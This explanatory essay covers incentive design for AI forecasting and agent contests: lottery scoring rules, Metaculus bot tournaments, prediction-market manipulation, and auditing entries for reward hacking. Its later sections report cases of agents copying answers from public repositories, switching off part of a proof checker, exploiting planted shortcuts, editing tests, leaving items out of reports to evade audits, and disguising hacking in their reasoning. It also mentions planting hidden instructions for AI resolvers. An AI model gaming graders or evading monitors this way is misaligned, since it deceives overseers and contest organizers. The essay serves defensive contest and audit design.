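Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always make honesty the single best strategy unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. Without that randomness, a contestant's forecast of a single event can have only four results once the rivals' forecasts are fixed: they win whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. Since they can report infinitely many probabilities, many different forecasts must have the same result, so a contestant who believes one of them can do just as well by reporting another.

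Their solution, called ELF, gives better forecasts a better chance in a lottery. With n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other contestants)

where R is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' average. For three contestants, the chances are:

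| Forecast | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42.8% | 19.5% |
| 60% | 36.8% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 20.3% | 47.0% |

If the first contestant believes the event is 80% likely, they expect to win 38.2% of the time. Reporting 100% would lower this to 36.8%. In the example with ten forecasters, reporting 100% instead of 60% would lower a contestant's chance of winning from 10% to 8.4%. When the best score won, the same change raised the chance to 60%.

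A simpler lottery, in which each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to their score, would not be proper. Each score would be divided by the total of all scores, which depends on whether the event happens, so contestants would shift their forecasts toward the less likely outcome. ELF avoids this by subtracting the average of the other contestants' scores instead.

ELF encourages honest forecasts, but as a result the best forecaster often loses. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a field of 100, a perfect forecaster competing against 99 people who are always completely wrong would win only 2% of the time.

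With many questions, the organizer can run a separate ELF lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues call this I-ELF. The chance that it picks the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But the guarantee of honesty holds only if contestants believe the questions are unrelated, which they won't if several depend on the same election. The organizer must also wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing any lots. Using a public source of random numbers would let contestants check that the draw was fair.

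### How many questions a lottery needs

Frongillo and colleagues showed that I-ELF needs far fewer questions to find a good forecaster than the original proof suggested, but that the number still grows slightly faster than the number of contestants.

They also proposed using multiplicative weights, a standard machine learning method. If Sᵢ is contestant i's total score over all questions, again with higher scores being better, contestant i wins with probability

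exp(ηSᵢ) / (exp(ηS₁) + … + exp(ηSₙ))

The organizer chooses η. A higher value favors the leaders more strongly but gives contestants more reason to exaggerate. For η below 0.25, Frongillo and colleagues prove that a contestant always has a better option than reporting a probability more than 4η from their true belief. This is weaker than a guarantee of full honesty, but the number of questions needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants.

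Their formulas give the following numbers of questions for a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best:

| Method | 100 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| I-ELF, original proof | 18 million | 2.3 billion |
| I-ELF, improved proof | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

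These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a real contest might need far fewer. However, they guarantee only a low standard of accuracy. Frongillo and colleagues measure inaccuracy by the average squared distance from the true probabilities, so a forecaster who is off by 30 percentage points on every question is still within 0.1 of a perfect one.

A more typical contest has about 300 questions. Suppose the best of ten contestants averages a Brier score of 0.15 and the other nine average 0.18. I-ELF would choose the best contestant about 13% of the time. Multiplicative weights, with η low enough to keep forecasts within 10 percentage points of what contestants believe, would choose the best contestant about 12% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 10% of the time.

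At this size, a lottery makes sense only if the organizer cares much more about honest forecasts than about finding the best forecaster. Otherwise, dividing the money according to scores is probably better, because it weakens the incentive to gamble and leaves less to luck than a lottery does.

### How Metaculus pays AI forecasters

Metaculus takes this approach. It starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper score. A forecaster's peer score on a question is

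100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters)

If three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% and it happens, their peer scores are about 38, −5 and −33. The scores on a question always add to zero. In the bot tournaments, Metaculus scores the forecast each bot has in place at a set time and ranks bots by their total over all questions.

Under Metaculus's standard rule, a contestant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, and those with negative totals get nothing. The top two bots in spring 2026 scored 5,442 and 5,293, so this rule would give the winner only about 6% more than the runner-up. Gambling for first place therefore makes little financial sense, although an operator might still do it for the publicity.

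The rule isn't perfectly proper. Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters with totals near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating, because they lose nothing if they score badly. Suppose a bot's total averages zero with a standard deviation of 500, roughly the standard deviation that the published margins of error imply for the spring winner. If the bot could double its standard deviation without lowering its average, its expected prize would quadruple, but only to about 2% of the winner's. Metaculus seems right that contestants can ignore this incentive.

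Multiple entries are a bigger problem. Two equally good bots would each earn a full share, so an operator could almost double its winnings by entering a copy. Metaculus therefore allows only one prize-eligible bot per user in its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. It also voids all of a contestant's entries if they use several identities to enter more than once. In spring 2026, bots called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut came second and fifth. If one user entered both, only one could win money. Without the one-bot rule, their combined share would have been about 50% larger than the winner's.

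Peer scores also limit what an operator can gain from decoys. A decoy that deliberately forecasts badly raises the peer score of everyone else who answered the question, including the operator's rivals, so it helps the operator's main bot only against rivals who skipped the question and therefore scored zero. In a field of 173, one confidently wrong decoy would add almost 4 points per question, which is small compared with the spring winner's average of 19, but the gain from ten decoys would be large enough to matter.

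Metaculus also bans human involvement in individual forecasts and requires each bot to post its reasoning. Operators must describe how their bots work or share the code, and must let Metaculus staff inspect it.

### Rule changes and results in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus's first bot tournaments, in 2024, used only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours and hid the human crowd's forecast during that time. In early 2025 it added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which measure forecasting ability better.

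Metaculus used to survey only prize winners about their methods. Starting with the fall 2025 season, it required all participants to complete a survey or lose eligibility for the next season's prizes. This should help show which methods work, because organizers can compare the methods of winners and losers. But operators can misreport their methods, so the right to inspect code is a better safeguard against cheating.

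By summer 2026, Metaculus was running three main seasons a year, each with a prize pool of $50,000 and 300 to 500 questions. It also ran MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes, in which software writes and resolves the questions.

The bots have improved quickly. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the best bots with that of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' combined forecast scored −20.0, where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026 it scored −1.3 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4. The professionals were still slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

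The spring results also suggest that operators now contribute something besides their choice of model. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with the same simple prompt. One of them won in the first quarter of 2025 and another came second in the next quarter, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. The maker of that season's winner, GreeneiBot2, says it ran several research processes at once and combined multiple forecasts, though Metaculus cautions that this may not be why it won.

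### Moving the price in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. For a contract that pays $1, a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

A trader can manipulate a prediction market by moving the price or by influencing the resolution, which is the outcome the organizer officially records. Moving the price usually costs money, because anyone who buys a contract for more than it is worth loses on average. Influencing the resolution is more dangerous because it can make worthless contracts pay out.

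Laboratory experiments suggest that traders can protect a market's price from manipulation quite well. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which some traders earned more if the price was high. They made higher offers, but the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market remained as accurate as before. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) describes a later experiment in which some traders had a reason to mislead outsiders who were using the price to make forecasts. These traders tried, but the outsiders' forecasts did not become less accurate.

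*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which manipulators can improve accuracy by making informed trading more profitable, which gives other traders a reason to become better informed.

A large field experiment is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traded in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose play money users could convert into charitable donations. They randomly raised some prices by 5 percentage points, lowered others by 5, and left the rest alone. No manipulation cost more than about $2. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

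Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Within a week, 33% of the gap disappeared in markets with an above-average number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. Recovery also seemed faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, perhaps because traders could consult that forecast as well as the price, but this difference could be due to chance.

Manipulation can also affect prices for days when traders have real money at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi later pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average cost of about $16. The effect shrank but was still visible six days later.

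The laboratory and field results are compatible if traders can correct for manipulation they expect but mistake unexpected manipulation for new information. Rasooly and Rozzi also made small changes that left the prices plausible, and traders might have corrected more of a 30-point change. Their markets averaged only 27 traders, so the results are weak evidence about markets where millions of dollars change hands.

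An AI forecasting contest is fairly safe from price manipulation if it scores forecasts against outcomes. An operator could push a market price to mislead rival bots that copy it, but the damage would be small. A bot that reports 65% when the correct probability is 60% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Contests that pay based on the market price before the outcome is known are much more exposed.

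Contests that rank traders by profit have two further weaknesses. An operator with two accounts can move play money to the one it wants to win by having the other sell it contracts far below their value. A prize for the largest balance also rewards gambling, just as a prize for the best Brier score does. Witkowski and colleagues note that a lottery with chances proportional to balances would fix the gambling problem. It would also remove the gain from moving money between accounts, since the operator's combined chance would stay the same.

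Even unsuccessful manipulation can make a market less useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that experiment participants acting as managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they relied too little on the price.

### Influencing the outcome or its resolution

By March 2025, users of Polymarket, a large prediction market, had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The market resolved to yes even though no agreement had been signed. Polymarket leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and traders accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but refused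 refunds.

Traders still disagree about whether this was manipulation or a hasty reading of the rules. Either way, the actual outcome was fairly clear, and the people recording it chose a different one. A vote is a poor safeguard if voters can also bet on the question, because the contracts may be worth more than the votes needed to decide it.

Many other markets have the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. Rasooly and Rozzi note that users create and resolve most Manifold markets themselves. In its tournaments, Metaculus alone decides how questions resolve, and it bars its staff and their immediate families from competing. It can correct a resolution after announcing the winners, but normally leaves the prizes unchanged. This gives contestants certainty, but an operator who causes a false resolution will probably keep the money if Metaculus doesn't catch it before the announcement.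 A short period for objections before payment would reduce that risk.

Automated resolution, as in MiniBench, may create another way to manipulate the outcome. If an AI system resolves questions by reading web pages, an agent could try to plant a false report or hidden instructions where the system will find them. Small prizes reduce the incentive to do this. For larger prizes, organizers should name a reliable source in advance and have a person check any outcome that would change who wins.

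Contestants may also be able to influence the events they forecast. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes a question about whether one of Metaculus' own bots would finish in the top 100 of another of its tournaments. The professionals put the chance at 0.7% and the bots put it at 81%. The bot did finish in the top 100. There is no sign of manipulation, but anyone competing in both tournaments could have made this slightly more likely by forecasting badly in the one where the bot was ranked.

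An organizer can judge this risk by comparing the cost of changing an outcome with what a contestant could earn by doing so. The $50,000 prize pool in spring 2026 comes to about $170 per question, shared among all the winners. That is too little to motivate anyone to alter Tesla's deliveries. But an agent with internet access might be able to change the number of comments on a web page or downloads of a small program for a few dollars, so these make poor questions.

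Contestants who know an answer in advance pose a different problem. One spring question asked whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, which some of its employees may have known. An employee's bot could have given an honest and accurate forecast without being good at forecasting. Organizers who want to measure forecasting ability should exclude contestants from questions about their own employer, even if those contestants can't affect the answer.

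## Audits, forfeits and disqualification

Forecasting contests are scored against later events, but in most other contests a high score may not reflect good work. To find out whether it does, the organizer has to audit the entry by inspecting it, and how the agent made it, more closely than the grader did. Audits take time, but in a winner-take-all contest the organizer can limit them to the winner, because a manipulated entry that loses earns nothing.

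### When auditing only the winner is enough

Suppose n equally good contestants compete for a prize V, so an honest one wins V/n on average. A contestant who manipulates the score comes first with probability w. The audit then catches the manipulation with probability d, and the contestant loses the prize and pays an extra forfeit F. Honesty pays better if

w[(1 − d)V − dF] < V/n

Solving for d gives

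d > (1 − 1/(nw)) × V/(V + F)

Taking back the prize is a weak penalty by itself, because it leaves a caught manipulator no worse off than an honest contestant who lost. Suppose a contest has a $100,000 prize, 20 contestants and an exploit that wins half the time. If manipulators lose only the prize, the audit must catch more than 90% of winning manipulators to deter manipulation. If they also forfeit $50,000, it must catch more than 60%.

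Auditing one entry at random would be almost useless here. Even with perfect audits and the $50,000 forfeit, a manipulator would expect to earn about $45,000, compared with $5,000 for an honest contestant. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) similarly finds that auditing contestants based on position or final rank deters cheating more efficiently than auditing everyone with equal probability.

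Weak contestants are harder to deter than the formula implies, because they have less to lose. Without a forfeit, the required detection rate is 40% for a contestant who would win honestly 30% of the time, but 98% for one who would win honestly 1% of the time. Contestants are also harder to deter when cheating saves them work. If an honest entry costs $3,000 to build and the exploit is free, the required rate rises from the original 90% to 96%.

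Forfeits matter most in large contests. As the number of contestants grows, the required detection rate approaches 100% without a forfeit and 67% with a $50,000 forfeit. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) cites a 2013 model by Ryvkin in which penalties are also crucial in large tournaments. The forfeit should grow with the prize, since the two affect the required detection rate only through their ratio. *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests* (O'Sullivan) likewise derives penalties proportional to prizes.

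### What to do with a forfeited prize

Whether a contestant gains from cheating also depends on what rivals do. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) points out that a contest can therefore have several equilibria. Contestants may all stay honest because the others do, or all cheat for the same reason. Giving the prize to the best contestant who didn't cheat reduces this problem.

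To see why, suppose two contestants are equally good, an exploit always beats honest work, and there is no forfeit. If the rival is honest, cheating is the better choice only when the audit catches less than 50% of manipulators. If the rival cheats and the organizer keeps the prize after disqualifying a winner, an honest contestant never wins, so cheating is the better choice at any detection rate below 100%. If the organizer instead offers the prize to the runner-up, after auditing that entry too, honesty is the better choice against a cheating rival once the detection rate exceeds about 41%. Above 50%, honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does.

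The runner-up needs an audit too, since it may have used the same exploit as the winner. *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) compared auditing either both contestants or neither with deciding separately whether to audit each one. According to Wu and Bayer's review, auditing both or neither deterred cheating better. An organizer holding a final between two agents should therefore probably audit both.

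Stricter enforcement can backfire in some models. *Cheating in contests* (2016) finds that tougher drug controls can increase doping when drugs substitute for legal effort, and can also reduce legal effort. That is a reason to check whether honest entries get better or worse after a rule change, instead of only counting disqualifications.

### What an audit examines

An auditor can read the agent's log, rerun the entry, try it on new test cases and ask for an explanation of the result, but each method misses some kinds of manipulation.

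The log is most useful when a manipulated entry looks exactly like an honest one. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent found the answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Another solved the task honestly, and both got full marks. Auditors should read the whole log, because agents often do honest work first. In the paper's cheating runs, the first attempt to cheat typically came 60% of the way through.

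Rebuilding an entry from its code on a clean machine exposes scores that depended on altered files or a changed grader, but it doesn't catch a trick inside the entry itself. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent submitted a mathematical proof with a setting that switched off part of the proof checker. The grader rebuilt everything from scratch and still accepted the proof. If the operator also submitted the agent, the organizer can rerun it. A much lower score on the rerun is suspicious, but it may only mean that the operator entered the luckiest of many attempts.

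New test cases catch entries that fit only the old ones. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that worked on the public test data but not on hidden data. On the numerical tasks, 72% of honest runs did worse on the hidden data, so a drop alone is weak evidence of cheating. But the drop was much larger for runs that used the shortcut. Their error typically rose by 1.005, compared with 0.012 for honest runs. New cases would not have exposed Astra's copied StarCraft bot, because it would have played just as well against new opponents.

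An auditor can also ask the operator why the entry works and how a small change would affect it. An agent can invent a plausible explanation, so the auditor should compare it with the log. Organizers should be careful about using explanations to decide what to audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report which parts of the input influenced their answers. If the checker looks mainly at the parts that a model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by leaving some out of its report. A simulated agent that maximized its payoff left out 37% of them. When the checker spread 10% of its checks across all parts regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

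If organizers audit only operators who admit to using outside code or unusual tools, operators have a reason not to admit it. Auditing every winner avoids this problem, and an organizer with many prizes can reserve some audits for winners chosen at random.

### How accurate automatic detection is

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect reward hacking. Coding agents received 154 hard programming problems and could read and edit the tests. The study then checked each solution on held-out tests, looked for edits to the test files and had AI judges read the code. People reviewed the flagged solutions.

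Held-out tests failed some honest attempts and missed some shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacking and three relied on shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcut solutions passed every test. The file check found six runs in which Gemini had changed or deleted a test file, but none of those changes improved its score.

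AI judges did better. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases of reward hacking and wrongly flagged three of the other 296 solutions. These figures may overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because Gabor and colleagues did not review most of the solutions that no method had flagged.

Later results are similar or somewhat worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four open models as judges of coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield, which combines AI auditors with records from the machines that run the agent and the grader. Gabor and colleagues also cite the error rates METR reported for a monitor of longer agent tasks.

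| Detector | Manipulated entries caught | Honest entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tested by Gabor and colleagues | 83% | 1.0% |
| METR's monitor | 83% | 4.6% |
| Four open models, tested in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* | 67–87% | 3.5–11.1% |
| BenchShield, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 83% | 3.6% |

In the example with a $100,000 prize, a detection rate of 83% would deter an average contestant who also faces the $50,000 forfeit, but not one who risks only the prize. Contestants who know the detector may find ways around it, so the detection rate in a contest could be lower.

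Long agent runs are harder to judge than short answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive models detect manipulation, using 5,021 cases. The two best wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of honest cases, and the worst flagged 35%. Among the models tested on every dataset, the four strongest had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower in long runs with tools than in the other cases.

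Detection also depends on what the auditor can see. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave a manipulated run a higher suspicion score than an honest one 97% of the time when it could read the agent's reasoning. Without the reasoning, the figure was 88% for runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were the hardest to detect. Zheng and colleagues found that an AI judge with only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time, compared with 96% for BenchShield when it reached a verdict. This overstates the gap for ordinary entries, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a verdict required evidence from the machines. BenchShield's audits cost $5 to $10 each, so an organizer with a large prize has little reason to rely on the transcript alone.

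### False accusations and appeals

The share of flagged winners who are innocent depends on how common manipulation is. With METR's error rates, 33% of flagged winners would be innocent if one winner in ten manipulated the judging, and 85% if one in a hundred did. Organizers can't easily know in advance how common manipulation will be. Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs for *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). On one programming benchmark, they confirmed reward hacking in 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 had passed, but in none of those that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

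Organizers should use automatic detectors to choose which entries people inspect, not to decide who loses a prize. *Incident-Arena* (2026) found that AI judges agreed more about which runs were relatively suspicious than about how to classify them. A graded score is useful for choosing what to inspect. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) scored 1,300 runs from 0 to 1, giving about 0.3 for a first suspicious action, such as probing the grader, and at least 0.85 for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Organizers can test their own detectors on runs that people have already checked, such as the 517 agent runs, 249 of them honest, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026).

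Wrongful disqualifications hardly change the incentive to cheat, but they can drive honest contestants away. If audits wrongly disqualify 20% of honest winners, who also pay the $50,000 forfeit, the detection rate needed to deter manipulation rises only from 60% to 62%. But an honest contestant's expected winnings fall from $5,000 to $3,500, so anyone whose entry costs $4,000 to build would lose money on average.

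Appeals can reduce this harm without giving up much deterrence. Suppose an audit catches 70% of manipulators and wrongly disqualifies 5% of honest winners. If appeals reverse 10% of the correct decisions and 80% of the wrong ones, 63% of manipulators and 1% of honest winners remain disqualified. With the $50,000 forfeit, 63% is still just enough to deter manipulation.

Organizers also need separate standards for withholding a prize and punishing a contestant. Luo and colleagues treat a passing run as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it, and a second judge then argues the opposite case. They call a pass a violation only if the evidence shows how the agent got around the test, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Other passes that don't solve the task count as unearned. In a contest, the operator should lose the prize for an unearned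 pass, and the forfeit as well for a violation. The evidence of intent should concern the agent, because operators would have a reason not to check what their agents did if the organizer had to prove that the operator knew.

Someone other than the original auditor should hear the appeal, using written standards, because people can disagree about the same evidence. When two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs by whether the agent had earned its pass, they agreed on 34, and the same researcher was stricter in all five disagreements.

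The organizer should give the accused operator the relevant parts of the log and say which rule the agent broke. After the appeal, it should publish its reasons so that other contestants know what is allowed. It should leave out the working exploit until it has fixed the flaw, since agents may copy even a cheat that a reviewer has rejected. After the fix, the organizer should run new attempts, because Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same answers reachable by another route. It should also rescore every entry and audit the new winner.

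### Collecting forfeits and delaying payment

A forfeit deters only operators who will have to pay it. Organizers can take deposits, but few small operators can put up $50,000. A ban can replace part of the deposit. If an operator expects to earn $5,000 in each of ten future contests, a ban costs it $50,000. But the ban costs nothing if the operator can return under another name or already plans to stop competing.

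Delayed payment avoids the second problem. In a doctoral thesis, Wu (2019) proposed a fund that athletes could draw on only well after their careers ended, and only if nobody had caught them doping. Unlike the threat of a ban, the threat of losing the fund doesn't weaken as an athlete approaches retirement, and the delay gives testers time to develop better methods. The policy compared favorably with bans and fines in a model and a laboratory experiment.

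AI contests could use a shorter delay. Suppose the first audit catches 80% of manipulators and a six-month wait exposes 60% of those it missed. Together they catch 92%, which is enough to deter an average contestant in the original example without any forfeit. But the organizer has to hold back most of the prize. If the organizer paid half at once and couldn't recover it, a manipulator would expect to earn about $7,000, compared with $5,000 for an honest contestant.

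Delaying payment also costs honest winners money, about $5,000 for an operator who borrows at 10% a year and waits six months for $100,000. The organizer could pay interest, and it should set the length of the delay before anyone enters. Publishing the winning entry and its log at the start of the delay would make it more useful, because losing contestants have a strong reason to look for problems.

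The people behind an entry may not share the risk equally. Wu and Bayer modeled teams in which a contestant did the work, a manager took part of the prize, and either could push the team to cheat. They predicted that moving part of the fine to the manager would reduce cheating if fines were high but could increase it if they were low. In their experiment, splitting the fine reduced cheating when fines were high and had no harmful effect when they were low. An organizer can make everyone who receives part of the prize liable for part of the forfeit.

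### Paying contestants to report flaws

An agent that finds a flaw in the grader can use it or report it. If a contestant can report the flaw and still compete honestly, a reward R makes reporting the better choice when

R > w[(1 − d)V − dF] − V/n

In the original example, the smallest sufficient rewards are:

| Chance that the audit catches the exploit | No forfeit | $50,000 forfeit |
|---|---|---|
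| 0% | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 25% | $32,500 | $26,250 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $7,500 |
| 60% | $15,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $0 | $0 |

Rewards therefore cost far less when they supplement audits than when they replace them. The necessary reward also falls if several contestants are likely to find the same flaw, as copies of one model may. With a 50% detection rate and no forfeit, a 50% chance that someone else reports the flaw first cuts the necessary reward from $20,000 to $10,000. Shared weaknesses help the organizer in this respect, although they make a contest easier to manipulate in other ways.

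Contestants can abuse a reward for reporting flaws in the grader. They may use a flaw first and report it only when an audit seems likely, and someone who helped write the grader could tip off a friend. The organizer should pay once for each underlying flaw, as in a bug bounty, rescore the reporter's earlier entries, exclude anyone who worked on the grader, and cap the total payout. If the reward is larger than an honest contestant's expected winnings, operators may spend their time attacking the grader instead of doing the task.

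Looking for flaws in the grader can also resemble an attempt to cheat. The safest arrangement is probably to let participants attack a copy of the grader before the contest, pay them for the flaws they find, and forbid probing the real one. Agents should still be free to report a flaw they come across during the contest. Given Ozer and Nti's results, being able to report flaws may influence agents more than the money does.

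### Whether penalties change what agents do

A forfeit costs the operator money, but it affects the agent only through the operator's choices about prompting, training or selection. Recent experiments mostly confirm that a warning in the prompt is unreliable. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against shortcuts, cheating fell only from 60% to 54% on average. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference.

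*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. However, those experiments used different tasks, and the paper aimed to collect examples of hacking, not to measure the effect of a warning.

Agents may need a prompt to connect a penalty with the cheating that caused it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write product listings in a simulated market. Invented claims led to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales, but this penalty alone hardly changed the listings. The share of invented claims among the agents' additions fell by 17 to 62 percentage points when they also received a note after each fall in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it, and kept the lesson in memory. A general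 note that didn't mention ratings had almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their models nearly always chose the most profitable report when the prompt listed the payoff for each option, but much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from the audit rule. An organizer who wants to influence the agent should therefore state the consequence of manipulation in the task. Neither experiment tested this in a long contest, where an agent usually competes once and never learns of its disqualification.

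Penalties during training can have a lasting effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that penalizing detected hacks in one training environment cut a model's hacking rate on a different coding test from 38% to 15%. An operator who trains a model on contest results could likewise penalize forfeited entries during training. Relying on training prompts that prohibit hacking seems riskier. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), such prompts delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised what they were doing. Auditors should therefore check what the agent did, even when its reasoning looks honest.

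If an audit finds one manipulated entry, the organizer should check the agent's other entries too. Roth and colleagues had three models play series of ten Wordle games with memory of the earlier ones. Once a model had cheated in a series, it almost always cheated again.
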